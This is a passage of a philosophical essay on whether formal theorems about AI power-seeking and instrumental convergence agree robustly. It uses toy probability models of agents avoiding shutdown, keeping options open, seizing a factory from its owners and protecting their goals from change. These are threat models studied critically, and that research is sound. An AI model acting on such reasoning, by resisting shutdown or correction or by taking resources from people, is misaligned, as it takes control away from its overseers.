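- **Choice by outcomes:** the agent compares its options by what they lead to and does not care about the acts themselves.
- **Symmetry assumption:** swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal.
- **Fixed goals:** the agent will have the same goal when it uses its options as when it acquires them.
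- **Free options:** getting and keeping extra options does not make the agent's outcomes worse on average.
- **Single agent:** nobody else chooses how to respond to what the agent does.
- **Long horizon:** the agent gives later results enough weight for extra options to matter.
- **Given list of states:** the result depends on which situations the modeller counts as different.

| Derivation | Choice by outcomes | Symmetry assumption | Fixed goals | Free options | Single agent | Long horizon | Given list of states |
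|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Yes | No | Argued for | No | No | Yes | No |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For shutdown | Yes |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klyubin and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
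| Gallow | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

A dash marks an assumption that has no role because empowerment involves no goal. The theorems that count permutations need the symmetry assumption, or something like it, only to predict behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow that an agent that cares about a region may lose up to Δ by stripping it of resources. Tarsney needs the symmetry assumption and a count of outcomes only for the results obtained by relabelling outcomes.

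The verbal argument makes the fewest of these assumptions and has the least precise conclusion. Every formal derivation assumes a single agent, even though the claim is about power over people.

The differences in mathematical framework matter less than they seem to. Turner later concluded that the power-seeking theorems don't depend on Markov decision processes, because they hold for any agent that maximizes expected utility over finite sets of lotteries. Tarsney's agents do much the same, and Tarsney notes close parallels between his definitions of power and instrumental convergence and those of Turner and colleagues. Turner also showed that permuting an agent's preferences instead of its utility function gives the same proportions, provided the preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory.

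### Two arguments that do most of the work

It seems possible that two short arguments account for most of the results, one about option inclusion and the other about symmetry.

If the set of outcomes B contains everything in the set A, then for any utility function

(the best value in B) ≥ (the best value in A).

The agent can always pick what it would have picked from A. This needs no assumption about which goals are likely, so it also applies to an agent whose goal we know. It also explains why goal-robust power is worth having. If the bus to the airport runs with probability 0.9, money for a taxi raises the traveller's chance of arriving from 0.9 to 1, and if the bus runs, the traveller still has the money.

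The symmetry argument is for choices where neither set contains the other. Suppose one choice leads to k outcomes and another leads to m different ones, and the agent can bring about any outcome on the side it chooses. If the symmetry assumption holds and there are no ties, each of the k + m outcomes has the same chance of being the best. The best outcome therefore lies behind the first choice with probability

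k/(k + m).

Inclusion guarantees that the agent loses nothing under any goal, while symmetry gives only a probability. But inclusion rarely applies exactly, because most real choices rule out some options.

Neither argument shows that extra options are worth much. With independent uniform values between 0 and 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. A second outcome adds 1/6 to this average, a fourth adds 1/20 and a tenth adds only 1/110. The probability k/(k + m), however, keeps rising toward 1 as k grows. Turner describes this second pattern in his dissertation when he writes that more parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. For example, an agent choosing between 100 outcomes and ten others has a 10/11 probability of finding its best outcome among the 100. But the best of the 100 is worth only about 0.08 more on average than the best of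 the ten.

The inclusion argument supports the following results:

- Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that extra resources are never harmful.
- Tarsney's propositions about inclusion and interiority, which add conditions under which the larger set is strictly better.
- Good's theorem that free information never lowers the value of an agent's best choice.

Omohundro and Bostrom make an informal version of the same argument for why agents would seek resources and survival, and they weigh the costs separately. The proof of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main theorem uses inclusion but must also show that the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose in the region.

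The symmetry argument underlies Turner and colleagues' results about average reward, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown, and Tarsney's propositions about relabelled outcomes. It also gives Gallow's bias toward having more choices. In the game with ten prizes, waiting can lead to any of nine prizes and stopping leads to one, so k/(k + m) is 9/10.

Either argument can apply to Gallow's example about keeping one's desires. The inclusion argument applies if the agent cares only about what it ends up getting, and the symmetry argument gives the figure of 2/3 if the agent also cares about whether its desires changed.

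The two arguments overlap, because the copies in the permutation proofs are cases of inclusion after relabelling. Tarsney's result about permuted interiority combines the two arguments in the same way.

Some conclusions depend on neither argument. The bias Gallow derives toward leaving less to chance arises because averages vary less than single values. Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its utility function relies on the agent judging changes by its present goal, and his argument for rationality relies on the threat of exploitation. Empowerment maximizers seek control because control is their objective.

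So the hypothesis is mostly right about keeping options open, but it is wrong about the instrumental convergence thesis as a whole, because separate arguments support preserving goals and improving one's reasoning.

### A candidate robust theorem

Weisberg's third step combines the common structure and the shared result into a conditional. For the derivations of power-seeking, it could read:

*Other things equal, suppose that an agent ranks its choices by the outcomes they lead to, that its goal is as likely to favour any one of these outcomes as any other, and that one choice lets it reliably bring about more of them than another does, at no extra cost. Then the agent is more likely to make the first choice.*

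This applies to survival, money or people only if we can show that they affect how many outcomes an agent can bring about. It also doesn't establish how far an agent would go in pursuing its goals, so it is much weaker than the claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

"Can bring about" has to mean that the agent knows how to bring the outcome about. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy on which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one permanent state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

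If the five outcomes have independent values with the same distribution, an agent that knew all this would find its best outcome on the right with probability 3/5. An agent that learned by trying actions at random would almost certainly never discover the two rare outcomes on the right. It would know of two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so it would go right with probability 1/3. With uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, but if we count only what the agent knows how to do, the right has 1/2. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that does this by replacing the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow for each reward function.

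### When options have a cost

The fourth step is to find out what breaks the connection. The assumption that extra options are free seems the easiest to doubt.

Take the choice between three outcomes and one, with independent uniform values between 0 and 1, and let each of the three cost c. The best of three uniform values has the density 3x², and the agent takes the costly side if x − c is higher than the value of the single outcome. For x above c, the probability of this is x − c. Averaging over x gives

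∫ from c to 1 of 3x²(x − c) dx = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The agent chooses the three options with probability 3/4 when there is no cost, 0.65 at c = 0.1, 0.501 at c = 0.25, and 0.27 at c = 0.5. The bias toward them is therefore gone once the cost reaches about a quarter of the range of values.

Having more options offsets a higher cost, but only up to a point. With k costly outcomes against one free outcome, the probability is k/(k + 1) − c + c^(k + 1)/(k + 1). For k = 99, the bias disappears at a cost of about 0.49. A cost of half the range always removes the bias, however many outcomes there are, because even the best possible outcome is then worth only 0.5 after the cost. This limit depends on values having a maximum. If values follow a normal distribution, enough extra outcomes will outweigh any fixed cost, though the number needed grows very quickly with the cost.

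Penalties matter even more when one set of outcomes includes the other. In the earlier choice between a set with X, Y and Z and a set with only X and Y, the agent took the larger set with probability 2/3. But if taking the larger set carries a tiny penalty, the agent takes it only when Z is the best of the three, which has a probability of about 1/3. The penalty therefore reverses the tendency, whereas it would hardly change anything in a choice between separate sets. Turner and colleagues' detour example gives the same figure of 1/3, for much the same reason.

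These costs can take forms other than money or energy. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to become rich. A moral objection can also be a cost, since c could be how much the agent dislikes taking power from people. Thorstad discusses a kind of misalignment called catastrophic underweighting, in which an agent gives some forms of human disempowerment much less disvalue than it should. In this calculation, that agent's c is too low.

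### When some goals are more likely than others

The cost calculation also covers one way the symmetry assumption can fail. The algebra is the same if the agent tends to value each of the three outcomes c less than the single one. If the agent tends to value them more, the bias would be stronger than 3/4, so dropping symmetry can either weaken or strengthen it.

The symmetry assumption can also fail because developers have deliberately trained the agent to have a particular goal. Suppose that with probability q the agent has a goal that ranks shutdown above everything else, and that otherwise its goal satisfies the symmetry assumption. The agent then chooses the hub over shutdown with probability 3/4 × (1 − q), which is less than 1/2 when q is more than 1/3. Increasing the number of outcomes beyond the hub to 99 raises this threshold only to 0.495. Adding more outcomes has almost no further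 effect, because their number matters only when training has failed to instil the intended goal.

The symmetry argument also depends on the list of states, as the Dreamland objection showed. The inclusion argument doesn't depend on that list, because a larger set still contains a smaller one after an outcome is divided into ten similar ones. So someone who doubts that there is any natural way to count outcomes can still accept that free resources do an agent no harm.

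### When goals change or the future matters less

An agent has less reason to keep its options open if its current goal will not guide the later choice. Suppose it expects someone to replace its goal with an unrelated one as soon as it reaches the hub. It will then settle in whichever of A, B and C suits the new goal, which is a random choice with respect to its current goal. The hub is now worth the average of the three values, and a uniform value for shutdown is equally likely to be above or below that average, so the probability of going to the hub falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

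If the agent's goal survives with probability p, the probability is 1/2 + p/4. This has the same form as the earlier formula for an agent that discounts later rewards, 1/2 + γ/4. Such an agent would have a reason to protect its goal, as Omohundro argued. But if it can't, its bias toward options shrinks in proportion to the chance that its goal will be replaced. This assumes that the agent cares only about its present goal. An agent that wanted to satisfy whatever goal it later had would still value the options, as the people in Kreps's theorem do.

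### Goals about actions

The derivations mostly assume that an agent cares about what its actions lead to. Turner has shown how much depends on this assumption by comparing goals about actions, observations and states. A small version of his example has a screen with two pixels, both dark at first, and a light that shows whether the agent is in control. The agent flips one pixel at each of three steps. If it flips the left pixel first, the light goes out, the screen stays as it is and the agent's later choices have no effect.

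| What the agent's goal is about | Possibilities after losing control | Possibilities after keeping control | Probability that keeping control is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

Each first flip begins four of the 2³ = 8 possible action sequences. If the agent's values for these sequences are independent and have the same distribution, neither first flip has an advantage. Turner concludes that for goals about action histories in general, there is no instrumental convergence without further assumptions, and optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching. He adds that we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it has consistent preferences over such histories.

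Goals about sequences of observations give the strongest convergence, because a long episode has far more possible sequences than final states. The usual Markov models give an intermediate degree of convergence. They build a sequence's value from the rewards of individual states, and a patient agent in Turner's example cares only about where it ends up.

In this comparison, the agent oddly continues to choose pixels after losing control, whereas a powered-off machine takes no actions at all. If we count the powered-off machine's future as a single history, keeping control is best with probability 4/5, even for goals about actions. The example shows that merely making an agent's actions ineffective creates no bias if the agent cares about the actions themselves.

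The same distinction explains why Gallow finds a bias toward more choices even though his agents may care about their own acts. In his game with prizes, waiting leaves more plans open than stopping does, whereas every first action in Turner's example leaves the same number open.

Turner also notes that goals about actions become goals about observations if the agent's previous action is included in what it observes. So the engineers' choice of inputs, or the modeller's description of them, can remove the tendency to seek power without changing what the agent can do to the world. This is similar to the objection about the student whose blog recorded every action. The problem seems more serious for the formal results than for the verbal argument, because the goals people worry about, such as making paperclips, rarely concern sequences of actions for their own sake.

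### When other agents respond

Much less is known about what happens when other agents can respond. Turner and colleagues have no theorem about this, but they cite game experiments in which artificial players that minimized a human player's empowerment became adversaries, and those that maximized it became helpful. In both cases the human's empowerment was the objective, so these experiments do not show how an agent with some other goal would treat people.

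More power for one agent need not mean less for another. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe in two halves, with people in one and an AI in the other, where neither side learns how well things went in the other half until the end of time. The AI may gather power in its own half, but this gives it no reason to seek power over the people. The post concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the environment. Gallow similarly argues that if we do not know an agent's ends, we have no reason to think that its power and ours are zero-sum, where power means the ability to pursue one's own ends.

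On Earth, people and machines do share an environment, and people can change which outcomes are available to an agent. Suppose that seizing a factory would give an agent access to three outcomes, while cooperating with the owners would give it two others. If nobody responds, symmetry gives seizing the factory a probability of 3/5. But the probability depends on how many outcomes are left after everyone has responded, so if the owners always retake the factory and leave the agent with only one outcome, it falls to 1/3.

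The owners' response could also make seizing the factory more likely. If they planned to leave a cooperative agent with one outcome instead of two, and could not retake the factory, the probability of seizing it would rise to 3/4. Levinstein and Rushing describe both possibilities informally. An AI without a body might want people around to trade with, but one that saw people as a serious threat to its survival might act more aggressively. The robust theorem does not determine which of these situations an agent would be in.

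### The group selection models

Wimsatt gives an example of models that agreed for a bad reason. Group selection is the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups, so that a trait spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. By the late 1970s, biologists had built a number of mathematical models of group selection. Almost all allowed for it but predicted that it would matter only under extreme conditions that seldom occur in nature. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical of it, and most of the simplifying assumptions differed between models.

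The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. According to Wimsatt, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions. This led Wade to examine twelve of the models in a 1978 review, where he found five recurring assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

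All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each alone made group selection look much weaker. One was that the trait depended on a single gene, which Wade's results with beetles contradicted. Another amounted to a form of inheritance that blends away the differences between groups. A third was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, which leaves out the more important source of selection.

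Wimsatt calls the resulting agreement illusory robustness. He thinks the modellers missed the problem because they all habitually treated groups as mere collections of individuals, which made the assumptions seem harmless.

The derivations of power-seeking somewhat resemble the biologists' models. In these examples, adding costs, replacing the agent's goal, shortening its horizon and letting it care about its actions all weaken the bias toward keeping options open. Adding other agents or making some goals likelier than others can strengthen or weaken it. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney state most of their assumptions openly, whereas the biologists had almost entirely failed to notice how unrealistic theirs were. Wade looked for the shared assumptions only after his beetle experiments had contradicted the models.

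## Whether the agreement counts as independent confirmation

Wade's experiments with beetles suggested that a dozen models of group selection had agreed largely because of shared mistakes. The derivations of power-seeking also share assumptions, but this does not settle how strongly their agreement supports their conclusion. Philosophers of science disagree about whether agreement among idealized models is ever evidence for their shared conclusion.

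### Agreement among false models

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that agreement among models usually does not count as independent confirmation. In Weisberg's reconstruction of their argument, a theorist who finds that several models imply the same result may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. In the first case, the result must be true, because a true model cannot imply anything false. In the other two cases, the agreement is not evidence for the result, because false assumptions can imply false conclusions as well as true ones.

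We know that all the models here are false, because no engineer draws a system's desires at random from all possible desires, and trained systems rarely follow an optimal policy. If Orzack and Sober are right, the number of theorists who have derived power-seeking from these models makes no difference to how well it is confirmed.

Levins replied that modellers do use observations, first when they choose the core of the model and later when they test its predictions. He described the search for robust results as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". This describes Volterra's fish model well, because people had seen predators eat prey long before anyone wrote equations about it, so ecologists could keep that part of the model and vary the rest. It fits power-seeking less well, because much of the core is the symmetry assumption. Theorists adopted that assumption because they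 did not know what agents would want, not because they had observed that agents' goals favour no outcome in advance.

Weisberg himself replies that robustness analysis only identifies a conditional, the robust theorem, and that our reason to believe it comes from what he calls low-level confirmation. A biologist cannot be sure that a population will keep growing logistically, but she can be almost sure that if it does, the logistic equation will predict its size. Her confidence comes from the past success of this kind of mathematics in describing populations.

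For power-seeking, the question then becomes whether the mathematics of choice describes trained networks well. Ngo's suggestion that networks might be good at following rules but bad at pursuing consequences is a reason to doubt that it does, and another theorem in the same mathematics would not resolve that doubt.

Weisberg also thinks that if a sufficiently varied set of models all have the common structure, the real system very likely has it too, but this seems too optimistic here. Many of the theorems treat outcomes symmetrically because theorists wanted results that did not depend on a particular goal. Their shared choice is not evidence that training also treats outcomes symmetrically.

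### Idealizations that stay in the model

In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) regard robustness analysis as a way of discovering hypotheses, not confirming them. One of their objections is that modellers only replace some of their false assumptions. For example, Henry Horn's model of how forests change assumed that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. Horn checked that his result did not depend on this assumption but left other false ones in place. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that agreement among models confirms a causal claim only if modellers have dealt with all the false assumptions.

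Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model could meet this standard, because every model contains idealizations. By the same reasoning, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the cause that interests the modeller, from tractability assumptions, which the modeller needs only to make the mathematics solvable. Robustness analysis should increase our confidence in a result if it shows that the result does not depend on the tractability assumptions.

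Their example is a result in economics that firms cluster in one place when, among other conditions, transport costs are low. Some models assume that these costs rise in proportion to distance, while others assume that part of the cargo "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Neither assumption is quite true, and they are false in different ways, but firms cluster in both kinds of model. The result depends on how high the costs are, not on their exact form.

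In the derivations of power-seeking, exact optimality and a particular way of discounting rewards look like tractability assumptions, but the symmetry assumption does not, because the conclusion can reverse without it. In the choice between the hub and shutdown, a random goal ranks shutdown first a quarter of the time. If training has more than a 1/3 chance of making the agent rank shutdown first, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal, the agent will probably shut down. Kuorikoski and colleagues would presumably call the symmetry assumption substantial, and they think robustness analysis is sensible only when the substantial assumptions are at least reasonably realistic.

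A similar case comes from auction theory. The revenue equivalence theorem states that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction bring in the same expected revenue. The theorem survives many changes to the model, but it fails if bidders' valuations are not independent. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova offer it as an example of a robust result that is false. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that robustness analysis worked as it should, because it showed that the result depends on an assumption we know to be false.

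Such a result can still be a useful baseline. One theorem in economics states that markets are efficient if there is no pollution, there are no public goods such as lighthouses, and everyone has complete information. Economists use it to explain why real markets are inefficient. Similarly, we could use the theorems about random goals to work out what to expect from an agent if training had no influence on which outcomes it favoured, and attribute any difference to training. This may be the best use for the symmetry results, but used this way they don't predict what trained agents will do.

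### What five successes would be worth

Bayes's theorem gives a way to calculate how much agreement should change our minds. The odds on a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by

(the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (the probability of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose we start with even odds on the instrumental convergence thesis, and there are five attempts to derive it. Each attempt would succeed with probability 0.9 if the thesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. One success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the attempts are independent, five successes multiply them by 3⁵ = 243, so the odds become 243 to 1.

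Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.2 that the derivations share a false assumption that would make all of them succeed whether or not the thesis is true. The probability of five successes is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.672 if the thesis is true, and
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ = 0.202 if it is false.

The odds are now only 3.3 to 1. They also stop rising after a few derivations.

| Successful derivations | Odds if they are independent | Odds with a 0.2 chance of a shared flaw |
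|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The odds that the thesis is true eventually fall because a long run of successes without a failure suggests a shared flaw. Even if the thesis is true, ten independent attempts would all succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. After five successes, the probability of a shared flaw has already risen from 0.2 to 0.46.

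Different success rates would not help much. The probability of the evidence cannot be more than 1 if the thesis is true, and it is at least 0.2 if the thesis is false, so the odds cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5 to 1. To raise that limit, we would have to reduce the probability of a shared flaw, and more derivations with the same assumptions do not do that.

### What it means for a derivation to succeed

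The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and it is unclear what they are probabilities of. A theorem is true whatever AI systems do, so k/(k + m) would still be the right probability for an agent with random goals even if every machine shut itself down when asked. Someone who already knew everything that follows from their assumptions would give each theorem a probability of 1 and learn nothing from its proof. *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen, 2026) attributes a recent version of this objection to McLoone, Orzack and Sober, who argue that existing accounts of robustness treat tautologies as evidence.

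Real theorists do not know everything that follows from their assumptions, so we could read the 0.9 as someone's confidence, before seeing a proof, that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. For instance, Turner and colleagues conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a stronger tendency, and they might have given this a probability of 0.9 before Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

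Success can also be read as a historical event, in which a theorist tries to formalize the thesis and ends up with a theorem that supports it. This event might not have happened, so it has a probability in the ordinary sense, but that probability depends on how many definitions the theorist was willing to try.

On either reading, the derivations are evidence for the thesis only if they were more likely to succeed if it is true than if it is false. This is plausible for Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would help with many goals. If that claim were false, someone looking for a proof might well have found counterexamples instead. It is much less plausible for the claim that trained systems will seek power, because the theorems would hold whether or not they do. If each success were 1.1 times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false, five independent successes would move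 even odds only to about 1.6 to 1.

### Scales and models

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, traces much of the appeal of robustness to a misleading comparison with measurement. If scales from several manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, that person should believe them. The person's real weight would explain the agreement because it causes the readings, while it would be a remarkable coincidence if each scale had a different fault and they all gave the same wrong reading. In contrast, nothing that happens in a lake causes a predator-prey equation to have a particular solution, so the truth of the conclusion does not by itself explain why the models agree.

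Kuorikoski and colleagues argued in 2010 that observing the same result in several models should increase our confidence in it because the models' successes are roughly independent, given that the result is correct. Harris objects that models in a robustness analysis share a core on purpose, so their successes are not independent in this way. Suppose we know that pesticide increases the prey in a certain lake, but we don't know why. If we learn that one model with negative coupling gives this result, we should become more confident that another such model will too. By contrast, if we already know someone's weight, one scale's correct reading gives us little reason to change what we expect from a scale by another manufacturer.

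The same is true of the derivations of power-seeking. Learning that Turner and colleagues' patient agents tend to keep their options open should lead us to expect something similar from Tarsney's random agents, since in both cases the larger set of options is more likely to contain the best one. Suppose that, after one success, each later derivation would succeed with probability 0.95 if the thesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The first success still multiplies the odds by 3, but the other four together multiply them by only 1.24. Five successes then give odds of 3.7 to 1, even without a separate chance of a shared flaw.

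Harris also considers a better version of the argument, in which the successes are independent given that the result depends on the core. If we know that it does, we already expect any model with the core to succeed, so one success gives us less reason to expect another. But most models also share some tractability assumptions, and even the successes of models that share none may not be independent. Suppose that at most one of two formulas for how fast predators catch prey is adequate. If the model with one formula gives the right result, we have reason to think that the other formula is inadequate, and so to expect less of the model that uses it.

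These arguments show that we cannot multiply the five ratios as if the derivations were independent, but the later derivations may still have some value.

### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach proposes an account that does not require independence. On his account, a new way of getting a result is useful if it can distinguish our hypothesis from a rival explanation of the earlier results that we have not yet ruled out.

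Harris's main example, retold in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. Einstein later explained the movement by random collisions with molecules, but a sexual drive in the pollen could also have explained it. Experimenters could rule that out once they saw the same movement in inorganic material, which no number of repetitions with pollen would have allowed them to do.

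Suppose, for example, that the target hypothesis and its rival each have a probability of 0.4 after the earlier results. The target implies that the next attempt will succeed, and the rival implies that it will fail. The remaining 0.2 belongs to other explanations, on which the attempt is as likely to succeed as to fail. The overall probability of success is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A success rules out the rival and raises the probability of the target to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

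For power-seeking, the target hypothesis could be that agents tend to keep their options open because a larger set of outcomes is more likely to contain the best one. On the rival hypotheses, the result comes from some special feature of the earlier derivations. If we start from Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal argument, the later work rules out the following rivals.

| Derivation | Rival explanation it rules out |
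|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The verbal argument only seems to work because its terms are vague |
| Turner and colleagues | The result requires a goal that keeps benefiting from more resources |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The result requires an agent that chooses optimally |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The result comes from counting goals that training would have excluded |
| Gallow | The result requires an agent that does not care about its own acts |
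| Tarsney | The result comes from adding up the rewards of states over time |
| Klyubin and colleagues | None, since they do not study agents with other goals |

This list somewhat overstates the agreement, because the derivations do not all reach the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, for example, is about taking resources, while Krakovna and Kramar's is about avoiding shutdown.

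Ruling out two rival explanations separately also does not rule out a combination of them. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal choice but count goals that training might exclude. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals compatible with training but still assume optimal choice. The result might therefore still require either optimal choice or the wider set of goals, and a trained system may have neither.

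Some rivals survive every derivation in the table:

- The result might require options that cost little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow the agent to lose something by taking resources, but only if it gains more elsewhere.
- It might require that nobody responds to what the agent does.
- When neither set of options includes the other, it might require goals that favour no outcome in advance.
- In the same cases, it might depend on how the modeller divides the world into outcomes.

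The arguments from option inclusion do not assume symmetry, but they do assume that options are free or nearly free. Each kind of argument therefore relies on an assumption that may be false of real choices. By Schupbach's standard, another theorem about a single agent with free options and symmetric goals would add very little. A theorem in which people respond to the agent would add much more, whatever its result.

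### Harris's dilemma

Harris thinks that Schupbach's account works for the pollen experiments but often fails for models. Einstein's hypothesis could explain the experiments because both were about the real world. When several models agree, we have to explain a fact about the models, and the truth of their conclusion is not enough to explain it. The target hypothesis therefore has to be that the conclusion is true and that the models are adequate for detecting it, for reasons other than luck.

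This creates a difficulty when the models make incompatible assumptions, as when climate models represent clouds in different ways. Someone who thinks the difference matters will hold that at most one model can be adequate, so for them the target is impossible. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter will expect the second model to agree with the first anyway, so no rival predicts that it will disagree. Harris concludes that the account also fails for someone who is unsure whether the difference matters, because it fails on both views.

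The derivations of power-seeking make incompatible assumptions of this kind. The agents that Turner and colleagues model care only about states, while Gallow's may also care about their own acts. Before seeing Gallow's results, most people would probably have been unsure whether this difference mattered.

But the argument about people who are unsure seems doubtful, and a version of Harris's example shows why. An investigator questions two people about a murder committed by one of two equally likely suspects. In Room A, exactly one of them saw the murder, and the other will guess. In Room B, it is equally likely that both saw it or that neither did, and their answers will match either way. The investigator thinks the two rooms are equally likely.

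The first person names a suspect. The target, that this suspect is guilty and both people saw the murder, now has a probability of 1/4. One rival is that this is Room A and the first person guessed wrongly, in which case the second person will name the other suspect. If the second person names the same suspect, this rival is false and the probability of the target rises to 1/3. So the investigator had both a target and a rival, although neither room alone would have provided both.

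Harris is still right that this misses something. The probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 3/4 to 5/6, but the entire rise comes from the possibility that this is Room A, where the target is false. Agreement can therefore be evidence for a conclusion in ways that Schupbach's account does not capture. Harris says much the same about Room A, where she thinks agreement increases the investigator's confidence through a happy coincidence.

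### Learning which assumptions matter

Lehtinen has a different objection to Schupbach, whose account requires the target to make the next success almost certain. Lehtinen argues that a modeller could be so confident only if the changed assumption already seemed irrelevant, leaving little to learn. This does not seem quite right, since the modeller can be unsure whether the target is true. In the calculation above, success was certain given the target but had an overall probability of only 0.5. The objection is stronger if the target is only that the core contributes to the result, because that does not guarantee success with every new set of assumptions.

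Lehtinen proposes two rules instead. When someone derives a result from a new combination of assumptions, we should become more confident that each assumption in the combination is needed. When someone derives the result without an assumption that earlier derivations used, we should conclude that it is not needed. The second rule prevents a modeller from making an irrelevant assumption look important by adding it to a derivation that already works. We learn most when we had seriously suspected that the result depended on the dropped assumption.

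Harris's argument against independence seems to rely on the first rule. One success with negative coupling makes us expect another only because it makes us think that negative coupling matters. Lehtinen points out that this gives defenders of robustness much of what they want.

Applying the rules to Turner and Tadepalli's work implies that the tendency does not require optimal choice and is more likely to require the assumptions they kept. Someone who had suspected that the whole result was peculiar to optimal policies should have learned a lot from this. Turner and colleagues should have learned less, because they already expected that others could extend their results.

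But the first rule applies to false assumptions as well as true ones. Each new theorem about a single agent with free options should make us more confident that the result needs a single agent and free options. Lehtinen accepts that false assumptions shared by all the models could still produce a robust result. So the agreement can make the robust theorem more credible while also giving us more reason to doubt that it applies to us.

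The rules provide "non-empirical" confirmation, since a proof adds no data. In earlier work, Lehtinen conceded that Orzack and Sober are right about direct evidence but argued that robustness can strengthen indirect evidence. For example, climate models use the same core assumption, that carbon dioxide raises temperatures, to reproduce past warming and predict future warming. If robustness shows that both results depend on this assumption, measurements of past temperatures also support the prediction.

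A similar argument for power-seeking would need a testable result from the same core. One candidate test is to train agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with many permuted reward functions, which Turner and Tadepalli did not do. If most of these agents left the first room, the result would support other predictions that rely on the same reasoning about larger sets of outcomes. It would not support the symmetry assumption, because the experimenter would have made the rewards symmetric by permuting them.

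### Knowing the conclusion in advance

Derivations can also depend on one another because of how modellers chose their assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues report Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's worry that modellers select false assumptions because these lead to the desired theorem. If so, the assumptions are not independent, even if no two models share any.

There is some reason to doubt that the derivations are independent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to formalize a conclusion that Omohundro and Bostrom had already stated. Turner and colleagues judged definitions of power partly by whether they fitted our intuitions, as in their example of the winning lottery ticket.

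It is normal to choose a definition that fits our intuitions. But if one of our intuitions about power is that it is useful for most goals, such a definition is likely to make power useful for most goals. In the extreme case, as Gallow pointed out, the claim that power is worth having becomes true by definition.

To estimate how much this would matter, suppose each theorist tries up to three definitions and publishes a theorem if any of them works. If each definition has an independent chance of working, with the same probabilities as before, a theorist succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 if the thesis is true and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 if it is false. A success now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and five successes give odds of 8 to 1 instead of 243 to 1. The number three is only an illustration, but even a little freedom to choose definitions can remove most of the agreement's value as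 evidence.

Kuorikoski and colleagues doubt that modellers as a group are biased in this way. An individual may want a result to be robust, but other researchers, with different skills and background knowledge, have an incentive to show that it is fragile. The work on power-seeking gives this view some support. Turner and colleagues published the detour example, in which seeking POWER is usually not optimal. Turner later showed that goals about sequences of actions need not produce convergence. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of power predicts what random agents will choose. Gallow, who thinks the thesis is mostly false, still found a bias toward having more choices.

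Partly negative results can make the positive ones more convincing. Return to the calculation with a 0.2 chance of a flaw that makes every derivation succeed, and suppose that four of the five succeed and one fails. The failure rules out the flaw, and the odds become

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 11.6 to 1.

This is much better than the 3.3 to 1 from five successes.

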